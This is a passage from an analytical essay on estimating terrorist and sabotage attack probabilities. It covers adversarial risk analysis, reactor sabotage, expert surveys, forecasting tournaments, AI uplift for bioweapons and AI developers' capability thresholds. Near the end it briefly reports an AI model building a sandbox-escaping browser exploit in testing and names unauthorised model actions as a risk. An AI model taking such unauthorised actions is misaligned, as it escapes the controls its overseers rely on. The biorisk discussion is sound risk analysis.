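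This conclusion assumes that smugglers are just as likely to use containers whether or not customs officers screen them. If screening reduced attempts by more than 60%, it would save more than its $6 cost, even if officers ignored every alarm. This bluff would stop working if smugglers found out. Inspecting after every alarm would raise the average cost to about $21 per container, more than the whole expected loss of $10. Smugglers might also switch to private boats or aircraft, so safer containers might not make the country safer. Merrick and McLay conclude that the value of screening depends on key estimates in the model and on what officials care about besides cost.

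Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, used container screening to compare event trees, influence diagrams, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these. They examined each method's assumptions, the probabilities it required, the level of risk it gave and what a manager could learn from it. They found that directly judging the probabilities of an attacker's decisions was complex, especially when the attacker adapts to the defences. Adversarial risk analysis and models like Parnell's helped divide the task into smaller judgements and showed how the risk changed when the defender acted.

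The comparison is good evidence that the newer methods make an analyst's assumptions easier to see. But it used illustrative examples instead of a record of what smugglers did, so it isn't evidence that the newer methods predict attacks more accurately.

### Guessing the attacker's aims

A fair objection is that the model replaces one guess with many. In the hijacking example, the government could have asked an expert for the chance of an attempt, but the model required more than a dozen judgements about what two classes of terrorists want, what they believe and what they think the government believes. If these judgements share an error, the 10,000 draws will not reveal it.

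The expected loss also depends on the estimates of motive. Suppose officials protect the bridge. If they estimate a 50% chance, instead of 32%, that the bridge is worth over five times as much as the tunnel, the expected loss is 30. If they estimate a 20% chance, it is 42. Officials would have little basis for choosing among these estimates, but all three give a loss well above the 18 that fixed probabilities give.

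The judgements may still be easier to make than a direct estimate. Someone who has studied a group may have a reasonable idea of whether it wants publicity or mass casualties without knowing how likely it is to attack a particular bridge. Analysts can also reuse that judgement when the defences change. Rios and Rios Insua mention an application to a ship owner preparing for pirates in the Gulf of Aden. Pirates' aims are probably easier to estimate than those of most terrorists, because pirates mainly want money.

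### Attackers who do not optimise

Both kinds of model usually assume that attackers choose the option with the best expected result. Rios and Rios Insua defend this assumption by citing research suggesting that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they are likely to do significant damage. The research supports the idea that terrorists respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that they compare every option or notice every change in the defences.

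The assumption affects what the defender should buy. In the example of anthrax and plague, suppose that the attacker has experience only with anthrax and will use it whatever the defender buys. The vaccine would then limit deaths to 2,000, while the detectors chosen using the model would leave them at 5,000. Planning for an ideal opponent protects against the most damaging choice, but it can waste money if the attacker is able to use only one weapon.

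An analyst can use a different model of how attackers decide. Rios and Rios Insua say that their method would work with other models of the attacker's behaviour. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender-Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, assume that defenders seek the best expected result but do not assume the same of attackers. They compared measures including infrared systems to protect aircraft from missiles and control of the ground around airports. In one case with large consequences, they preferred combining these two to using any single measure. Dropping the assumption that attackers seek the best expected result makes the model more realistic, but the analyst then has to estimate how attackers depart from the best choice.

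### The output is still a judgement

The probability that adversarial risk analysis produces is a degree of belief, like the experts' estimates in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. The 75% in the hijacking example is the share of imagined terrorists who would attack, so any error in how the government imagined them affects the figure. More draws would make the figure more precise but would not make the assumptions behind it more accurate.

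The 75% applies to one group deciding once whether to attempt a hijacking, so it isn't a yearly frequency. The number of attempts to expect also depends on how often such groups consider a hijacking, which the model doesn't estimate. If two groups did so each year, the government should expect 1.5 attempts a year, but if one group did so every 50 years, it should expect one attempt in about 67 years.

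Real data on attackers' decisions can be hard to obtain. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to monitoring the internet for terrorist activity, but uses artificial data because real data were lacking. Its calculations show that an analyst can apply the method to such a problem, but not whether the resulting probabilities match what terrorists do.

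## How far attack probabilities can be checked

A degree of belief can still prove inaccurate. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 80 of them, the forecasts were poor, however good the reasoning behind them. All four approaches to sabotage depend on whether outcomes can show an attack probability to be poor in this way. The case for refusing to quantify is strongest if nobody could ever discover that a number was wrong, while under the other three approaches someone still has to judge a probability.

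### What a clean record rules out

The world's commercial power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and no known act of sabotage has caused a large release from any of them. A record like this limits how high the rate can be. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. So if nothing has happened in *N* trials, the rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

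For 20,000 reactor-years, the limit is 1.5 in 10,000 a year. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that accidents would melt a core 0.5 times in 10,000 reactor-years. The record is therefore consistent with sabotage causing large releases three times as often as the study expected accidents to melt a core, so half a century without successful sabotage has not shown that sabotage matters less than accidents. Lowering the limit to the study's core-melt figure would take a total of 60,000 reactor-years without successful sabotage. With a little over 400 reactors running, reaching that total would take about another century.

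A comparison with real accidents gives a similarly weak result. Two accidents at commercial plants, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, have caused large radioactive releases. If sabotage and accidents were equally likely to cause such a release, there would still be a one in four chance that the first two were both accidents.

The rule of three also assumes that the rate is constant and that the reactors are alike. Neither assumption is safe when people choose the time and place of an attack. Suppose ten reactors have stood close to a war for five years. That is 50 reactor-years, which gives an upper limit of about 6% a year for each reactor, 400 times the limit from the whole fleet's record. Quiet decades at other reactors are weak evidence of what a commander or saboteur near these ten will do.

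Finally, the limit applies only to successful sabotage. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the same record is consistent with up to 1.5 attempts per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one worldwide every 20 months. Counts of attempts would be stronger evidence than counts of disasters, but governments keep some attempts secret.

### From small attacks to large ones

The record of terrorist attacks is much longer, and most of the attacks in it are small. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used the small attacks to estimate how often a very large one should occur. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people in their data, so that it could not affect the estimate. The deadliest remaining attack was a 2007 truck bombing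 in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500.

They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the death tolls in each sample, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 or more. They averaged this chance over the samples to account for the strong influence of a few large attacks on the curve.

A power law is one curve that fits the data. Under a power law, the frequency of attacks falls by a constant factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. With the exponent that Clauset and Woodard estimated, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. A given deadly attack then has about a 2.7 in 100,000 chance of reaching the scale of September 2001. Among 13,274 attacks, the expected number on that scale is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is about 30%.

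Two other curves fit the data about as well but fall away faster at the top. Clauset and Woodard calculated results for all three, and made forecasts for 2012 to 2021 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks:

| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
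| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Letting the computer also choose where the power law begins raised the historical estimate to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Using only attacks before 1999 gave a similar result, so the estimate does not depend on later attacks. The best-supported conclusion is that an attack on the scale of September 2001 was not a freak event. Any single figure for its probability is much less certain, because the choice of curve alone changes it nearly threefold.

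No single attack between 2012 and 2021 killed as many people, but this is only weak evidence for the log-normal curve over the power law. At 2,000 attacks a year, the log-normal gave an 81% chance of a decade without such an attack, and the power law gave 54%. Someone who thought the two curves equally plausible in 2012 should have been only 60% confident in the log-normal by the end of 2021.

The forecasts also assume that the process behind attacks is stable, which Clauset and Woodard consider unlikely over long periods. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published comment on their paper, questions whether analysts should predict rare events from history alone. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future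 probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), Clauset and Woodard reply that the worldwide pattern of death tolls is surprisingly regular, and that data on smaller attacks may therefore allow accurate estimates for large ones.

The regularity is real evidence, and it makes the method useful for insuring against terrorism in general, but much less useful for assessing a particular target or weapon. The method does not predict where the next attack will happen, and the data include few biological or chemical attacks of any size. For reactors, an analyst would need a long series of sabotage acts of increasing severity, and Sholly's eleven incidents are too few to show how the curve continues.

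### Expert forecasts twenty years later

Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, asked specialists for attack probabilities with a deadline, so outsiders can compare the answers with events. Richard Lugar was an American senator who had helped create a programme to secure Soviet weapons. He sent questions to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. They gave these probabilities of at least one attack somewhere in the world:

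| Attack | Five years: median | Five years: average | Ten years: median | Ten years: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The experts behind these averages disagreed widely. Six put the probability of a nuclear attack within five years at or near zero, while nine put it at 50% or more. Four thought an attack within ten years was certain. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reconstructed the individual answers from Lugar's charts and found that the type of attack and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation. The rest came from differences among the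 experts that the survey did not record.

Booker and colleagues also found that about 12% of all answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in the band on either side. They suspect that many experts simply answered 50%. Some of those experts may have meant that they had no idea, in which case their answers were wrongly averaged in as high estimates.

None of the attacks happened. In December 2009, the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that the coming year would have to be very grim for the five-year estimates to be valid. Booker and colleagues also judge the experts' predictions poor, and think most answers should have been below 10%.

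The record is not enough to support either judgement. If the chance of a nuclear attack over ten years was 29.2%, there was a 71% chance that none would occur. Even for all four kinds of attack together, the ten-year averages imply about a 20% chance of no attack if the risks were independent, which Lugar pointed out they were not. He roughly estimated the chance of any such attack at as much as 70%, which leaves at least a 30% chance of none.

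The longer record is somewhat more informative. Four five-year periods had passed by 2025 without a nuclear attack. If the chance was the same in each period, the probability of that outcome depends on it as follows:

| Chance of an attack in five years | Chance of four quiet periods |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 55% | 4% |

Twenty years without an attack rule out a five-year probability above about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. This record is strong evidence against the estimates of the nine most worried experts, but it is too short to distinguish the median expert's estimate of 10% from 1%. Booker and colleagues started from the experts' answers and used Bayes' rule to update them on the record, which lowered the average five-year probability only from 16.4% to 12.8%. They offer this calculation as an illustration because they doubt the quality of the survey.

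A more extreme forecast is easier to test. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, or perhaps 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) replied that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower. Garwin was forecasting one year, so the lack of an explosion since then does not refute him. But a constant 20% a year would have given about a 1% chance of reaching 2026 without an explosion, compared with about 68% at 2% a year.

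An absence of attacks might also mean that the warnings worked. Lugar wanted governments to do more to secure weapons and materials, and 79% of the experts who answered the question thought their countries were spending too little on this. If such efforts stopped a plot, the high forecast would have been reasonable when the expert made it. But people who work on a threat may also tend to overrate it, and the outcome alone can't show which explanation is right.

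Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll and said he had chosen experts whose opinions he valued. Booker and colleagues found that 105 of 119 documents citing the survey still used its results without rejecting either the method or the findings.

A more structured survey would improve the procedure but would not supply the missing outcomes. In a Delphi study, specialists answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used this approach for biological weapons in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*. They argue that anyone weighing the security risks of biological research must first determine how likely such weapons are to threaten national security, an assessment they describe as fraught with uncertainty. If the specialists' answers converge in a second round, the specialists may have corrected mistakes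 or merely deferred to one another, and correlated errors would remain in either case.

### Forecasts that someone scores

Forecasting tournaments improve on one-off surveys because the organisers ask many questions and score every answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

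Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in a chapter of *The Future of Risk Management*, argue that people can improve their forecasts of unique geopolitical events. The probability of a one-off event, such as an election or treaty, can be worth discussing because a forecaster who answers hundreds of such questions builds up a record. That record does not imply that the forecaster can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack from a 1 in 100 chance.

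Ordinary scores barely reflect such differences. If the true chance of an attack is 0.1% and a forecaster gives 1%, this tenfold error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. Giving 50% to an event with a true chance of 60% worsens it by 0.01, more than 100 times as much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes the same criticism, that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for weakness in telling 40% chances from 60% chances. The paper recommends also reporting a logarithmic score, which severely penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Under that score, the penalty for the tenfold error is about a third of the penalty for the error on the 60% event.

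Good calibration can also mislead. If 3 of 300 possible attacks occur, a forecaster who gave each a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which three to prevent. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls the missing skill resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to those that don't. Officials who choose where to post guards need resolution more than calibration.

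The largest recent test that included weapons questions shows how hard it is to demonstrate either skill. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to be resolved, including some on biological and nuclear weapons. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

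Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts "no attack" scores almost perfectly until an attack happens, so it is nearly impossible to beat over a few years without one. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

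A low probability can be visibly wrong if the event occurs. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. That question was about technical progress, so the result is little evidence of how accurately people forecast attacks. Accuracy on the short-range questions also wasn't associated with any particular view of long-range risks, so an official can't settle a dispute about catastrophic attacks by asking whoever best forecasts next year's events.

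The form of the question creates a further bias. "Will terrorists set off a nuclear bomb by 2030?" can close early only if they do, which gives forecasters a reason to raise their answers, because only a high forecast can be rewarded soon. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) also examined the opposite case, using 197 events that could be ruled out early but not confirmed until the end, such as Germany winning the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts for these were lower on average than for questions with a fixed closing date. The effect was less clear than for questions that can close early only if the event happens, as with attacks.

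AI forecasters have made it easier to answer large numbers of questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that each generation of language models forecasts better than the last and that they were approaching the accuracy of superforecasters. Much of that evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI and human forecasters. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the test has only yes-or-no questions and that no benchmark measures skill at deciding which questions to ask. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but choosing the right questions is important for sabotage because analysts may overlook an attack route entirely.

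Past attacks are also a poor test for AI models, because their training data may include the outcomes. A fair test has to use events that have not happened yet, and collecting enough rare attacks to test a model takes as long as it does for a human forecaster.

### Which estimates could fail a test

How soon anyone could expose an exaggerated estimate depends on the rate it claims. By the rule of three, a period without any attack contradicts a claimed rate once it is about three times the average interval between attacks:

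| Claimed rate | Quiet period needed to contradict it |
|---|---|
| 10 a year | about 4 months |
| 1 a year | 3 years |
| 1 in 100 years | 300 years |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 30,000 years |

Analysts can test estimates for frequent attacks that leave a public trace, such as bombings across a region or hijackings of ships. They can count the attacks, see whether the numbers change after a new defence, and correct their estimates within a few years. They can also test estimates for parts of a rarer attack, using guard exercises and records of thefts, arrests and failed plots.

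A yearly attack probability of 1 in 10,000 for a single nuclear plant can't be checked against that plant's record. Even with the combined records of 400 reactors, it would take about 75 years without an attack to contradict it. Estimates for biological attacks are also hard to check. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of one kind of biological attack from 0.15% to 1.0%, and it would take about 300 years without such an attack to contradict the higher figure.

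An estimate that is too low can be proved wrong much sooner than one that is too high, but only by an attack, and until then it can look correct. If an analyst estimates a rate of one attack in 10,000 years and an attack comes within ten years, either the estimate was wrong or an event with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 occurred. An estimate that is too high leads to centuries of unnecessary spending before the record of attacks is long enough to show the error.

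## Estimating biological misuse of AI

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so analysts cannot estimate how much AI adds to the danger by counting past attacks. They do have results from AI developers, who test how well their models answer virology questions, and from researchers, who have measured whether the models help beginners in a laboratory. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that such results are inputs to a risk model, not estimates of risk. To estimate risk from them, an analyst also needs the baseline risk, which is the risk when the attacker has little or no help from AI, and the uplift, which is the increase in capability or chance of success that AI provides.

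### From a test result to a yearly risk

Luca Righetti's 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate biological misuse of AI. It covers only cases in which one to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

The model multiplies six factors: how many people have the relevant education and enough money, what share could make the virus in a laboratory, what share of those would also overcome the obstacles outside it (such as avoiding detection), how many of the people able to do all this would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill. The table gives the central estimates for the first four. Where there are two figures, the second assumes help from a more capable future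 AI system:

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack (product) | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

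Without AI, for example, 1% of the 20 million graduates could make the virus, and 26% of those would overcome the other obstacles, which leaves 52,000 people. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, the chance of an attack by one of them is about 0.16% a year. The total for all three groups is 0.8%. GovAI estimates that one release in five would become an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. A simulation that draws each input from a range gives 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with AI, which is seven times as high.

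The AI scenario assumes two hypothetical test results and no new safeguards. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of graduates who can make the virus by 10 percentage points. In the other, a panel of judges rates attack plans that people wrote with AI's help as satisfactory. Righetti also makes two assumptions that neither test would establish. The first is that AI doubles the PhDs' success rate, and the second is that graduates and other people become twice as likely to try because success looks easier.

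### The input that matters most

The rate at which capable people would try is the hardest input to estimate, and it has the largest effect on the yearly risk. GovAI's range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million. With the other inputs at their central estimates, the baseline risk is about 0.05% a year at the bottom of that range and 1.25% at the top. Varying this rate across its range therefore changes the yearly risk more than the whole AI scenario does.

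There is little evidence on motive. Among people known to have sought biological weapons over 30 years, about two graduates might have pursued an epidemic if they had been able to, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests 0.1, and the estimate of 0.03 for graduates lies between the two. Public records may also miss most people with harmful intent. They show about eight American incidents involving one poison this century, but some specialists told GovAI that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

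Motive also accounts for much of the increase in the AI scenario. If AI made all three groups as capable as the scenario assumes but nobody became more likely to try, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to about 0.7%, not to 1.1%. Nearly half the increase therefore depends on the assumption that easier attacks attract more attackers. The assumption is plausible, since a person is more likely to start a three-month project than a year-long one that will probably fail, but a laboratory trial can't test it.

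The ratio between the risks in the two scenarios is more reliable than either estimate alone. If capable people in every group are ten times less likely to try than GovAI estimates, both risks fall tenfold, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. Officials can use this ratio to judge whether a new model increases the risk, but they also need to know the absolute risk to decide how much to spend on safeguards.

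The number of deaths depends about as much on the size of the epidemic as on motive. GovAI estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Its main estimates are 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the yearly risk would rise only a little further, to 1.3%, but deaths would rise to 52,000 a year because each epidemic would be worse.

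These figures are too low for comparing costs and benefits. The report calls them expected deaths, but they are medians from the simulation, and a few enormous epidemics pull the mean far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, GovAI's range of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without AI implies a mean of roughly 8,000 or 9,000, about four times the headline figure. The same correction applies to the scenario with AI.

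Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, though some reviewers' ranges for the same input didn't overlap at all. With AI, the specialists' median estimate of deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, while Righetti's rose sevenfold. All 11 reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their rough agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks.

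### Asking a larger panel

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the risk directly. Participants gave the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and estimated how that chance would change if AI systems reached certain levels of ability.

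The median specialist gave these answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey:

| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

In the last row's scenario, AI companies prevent users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and the law requires DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. The specialists expected these two safeguards together to remove almost 90% of the added risk. Their forecast assumes the safeguards work as intended, and nobody has tested it against determined attackers.

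About four in five of the specialists had doctorates, and most had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the organisers recruited partly from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, where worried people are probably over-represented. The forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* dismisses an earlier survey partly for choosing people already concerned about existential risks. The 2025 sample is larger and better qualified, but its median still describes its participants, not biologists in general.

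The survey's 0.3% and GovAI's 0.15% are similar, but they measure different things, since the survey counts epidemics from any human cause and sets a higher minimum death toll. They are also not independent, because Righetti helped to run the survey and used some of its answers in the GovAI model. Among those answers, estimates of how many graduates would try to start an epidemic ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million a year.

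Most survey participants had thought AI would not match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That met one of the survey's conditions, so if the specialists' conditional answers were right, the risk in 2028 should now be about 1.5%. Yet a panel surveyed after that result still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak. Either the second panel trusted the test less as a sign of danger, or people give higher estimates when an event is hypothetical than when it has happened.

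### A trial in the laboratory

An AI model that does well on written tests may not help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

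Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about 10 percentage points lower with AI to one about 7 points higher. The 10-point gain in GovAI's scenario therefore looks unlikely for these models and these beginners.

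The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even some harm. They estimated an 86% probability that AI helps.

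The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required genetic design.

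The result makes little difference to GovAI's estimate. In the pooled analysis, the estimated gain for the core sequence was 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI multiplied the success of graduates and other people by that factor and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to about 0.18%. At the low and high ends of the interval, it would be 0.15% and 0.22%, respectively.

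This calculation leaves out the PhDs, who account for about three quarters of the baseline risk. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI might help them more. If it doubled the PhDs' success rate and helped nobody else, the yearly risk would be about 0.28%. A trial with beginners doesn't test whether AI has had this effect.

GovAI assumed that 1% of graduates could make the virus without AI. If the true figure were 6.6%, as in the trial's internet group, the baseline risk would roughly double, to 0.34% a year. But the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and never required participants to combine them into one project, so real attackers would probably succeed less often than the participants.

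The trial measured ability and provides no evidence of how many people want to cause an epidemic. Its results apply to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating those results as a worst case for newer systems or for models connected to laboratory tools. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer, and there appears to be no published repeat of this one with 2026 models.

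### How forecasters reacted

Unlike the risk of an attack, the result of a trial is something that forecasters can get wrong within months. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict it before they knew the outcome:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
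| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, gave the least accurate estimates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, so the ranking could partly reflect chance. It is still a reason for caution in relying on specialists for the success rates in a chain of steps like this, as the Department of Homeland Security did in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

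The same people estimated the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. The question included laboratory accidents, so the answers are not estimates of misuse alone. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. After 65 of them learned the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2%. Thirty left their forecasts unchanged, 26 lowered them and nine raised them.

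Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and their median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in beginners' success rate thus roughly doubled the forecast, which makes sense if most of the risk comes from people who are already skilled, or if few beginners want to try. The forecasters didn't expect such a gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because these forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the first trial, and most participants in the earlier survey had underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test.

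### Whether to publish a number

The case against such estimates is that the arithmetic makes guesses look like findings. A reader who remembers that AI might raise the risk to 1% a year will probably forget that the range runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. GovAI acknowledges that experts can reach very different conclusions even with similar models, as Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did on nuclear terrorism. The inputs with the widest ranges are motive and the size of the epidemic, the two that testing an AI system cannot help estimate.

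*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticizes assessments that lack a sound method and calls for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm, along with realistic, properly controlled experiments. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly meets this demand. But a Federation of American Scientists report (2026) explains that uplift is hard to quantify, and a credible baseline hard to set, because biological data are uncertain, results vary between environments, and laboratory work depends on skills learned through practice.

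Officials and companies have to decide on safeguards even when the risk is uncertain, and a rough estimate is often enough. GovAI values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in its AI scenario at about $100 billion. On that estimate, a safeguard that prevented half of them would be worth $50 billion a year. It would be worth $5 billion if the estimate is ten times too high, and $500 million if it is a hundred times too high. A filter that costs $100 million a year is worth buying in all three cases. A delay that costs $20 billion a year is worth it only if the estimate is roughly right, so anyone proposing one needs to know the risk to within a factor of about two.

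This argument is persuasive for cheap safeguards, but it depends on AI reaching the abilities in the scenario, which the mid-2025 models did not show in the trial. It also requires someone to state the risk's order of magnitude. If a developer only calls the risk "low" or "serious", others can't check whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

Analysts can make clear that their estimates are rough. Touzet and colleagues describe the British government's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact. GovAI plots its own estimates on a similar chart and offers an online version of its model in which readers can change any input. A reader who disagrees about motive rather than AI, and thinks capable people are a hundred times less likely to attack, can enter that figure and get a risk a hundred times lower.

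## Whether the nuclear limits apply to frontier AI

GovAI's biological model includes an estimate of how many people would try to start an epidemic. AI developers mostly leave such estimates out when they decide whether an AI model is safe to release. They use capability thresholds instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an announcement of the company's revised safety rules, describes these as conditional, or "if-then", commitments to stricter safeguards.

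### What developers decided in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still testing. On 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In tests by specialists, Astra built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

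Neither condition concerns how many people want to attack such systems. OpenAI names malicious users as one source of severe cyber harm. Another is unauthorised actions by the model, which are not misuse. OpenAI concludes that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release, but doesn't estimate how many users will try to defeat them or how many will succeed.

The biological thresholds are similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two. The first, which Anthropic calls CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second, CB-2, covers significant help to stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to hugobowne's *CB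 Threat Models*, Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, probably crossed CB-1, and described the catastrophic risk in that category as "very low but not negligible".
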